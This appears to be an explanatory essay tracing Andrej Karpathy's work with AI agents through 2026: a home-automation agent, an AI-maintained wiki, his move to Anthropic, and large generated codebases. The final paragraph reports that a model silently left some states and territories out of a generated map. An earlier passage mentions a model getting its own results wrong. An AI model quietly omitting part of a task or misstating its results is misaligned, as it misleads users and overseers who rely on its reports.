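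In January, the month before an agent built the home-camera dashboard from one instruction, Karpathy set up an agent called Dobby that ran continuously and took orders over WhatsApp. He asked it to find his Sonos speakers, and it searched his home network, worked out how to control them and played music after about three requests. It later controlled his lights, heating, window shades and pool, and messaged him when a delivery truck arrived. He didn't give it full access to his email and calendar, partly because he was worried about security and privacy.

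These projects were easy to check, because one could hear whether the music played. Putting a program online for other people to use was harder. In a post on 26 March, Karpathy (2026) recalled that the hardest part of building menugen, his app for illustrating menus, had been setting up payments, user accounts, a database and a domain name. He wanted an agent to do all of this from one request, which he considered "just barely technically possible".

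On 2 April he wrote that much of his use of models had moved from code to organizing knowledge. A model maintained a private wiki for him, which he rarely edited himself. On one research topic, the wiki had grown to about 100 articles and 400,000 words. The share of his code that agents wrote had therefore become a less useful measure of how much he relied on them.

### After he joined Anthropic

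Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026. Axios reported that his job included helping to start a team that would use Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its core knowledge. He had tried something similar with autoresearch, but with far less computing power than Anthropic has.

He wrote his January post before he took the job. He was already open to returning to a laboratory when he spoke to No Priors in March, but in February he had publicly criticised Opus for getting its own results wrong. His praise of Claude models after 19 May deserves more caution because he was an employee by then.

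He had described the problem himself in the March interview. He said that people at a leading laboratory have a large financial interest in it, that "there are certain things you can't say", and that there are other things the organisation wants them to say. But he also said that outsiders don't know what the laboratories are developing and gradually lose touch. His later statements may therefore be better informed as well as less independent.

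On 9 June, three weeks after joining, he wrote of Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". He gave examples such as custom dashboards and much larger test suites, but no measurements. In August he had Claude Opus 5 turn the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* into a 3D scene for a web browser. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that the model wrote 5,500 lines in about two hours, for roughly $10. Karpathy published the code and considered the result a "vibe check" rather than a strict benchmark.

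In November, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 45,000 lines of code in seven hours for Karpathy's data map of the United States, more than five times the length of nanochat. It left out some states and territories without saying so. Karpathy had complained in January about agents making choices for the user in this way, but the problem had become harder to catch by reading the code. A programmer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 90 hours to check all of it. A test comparing the map with a list of states and territories would find the gaps immediately.
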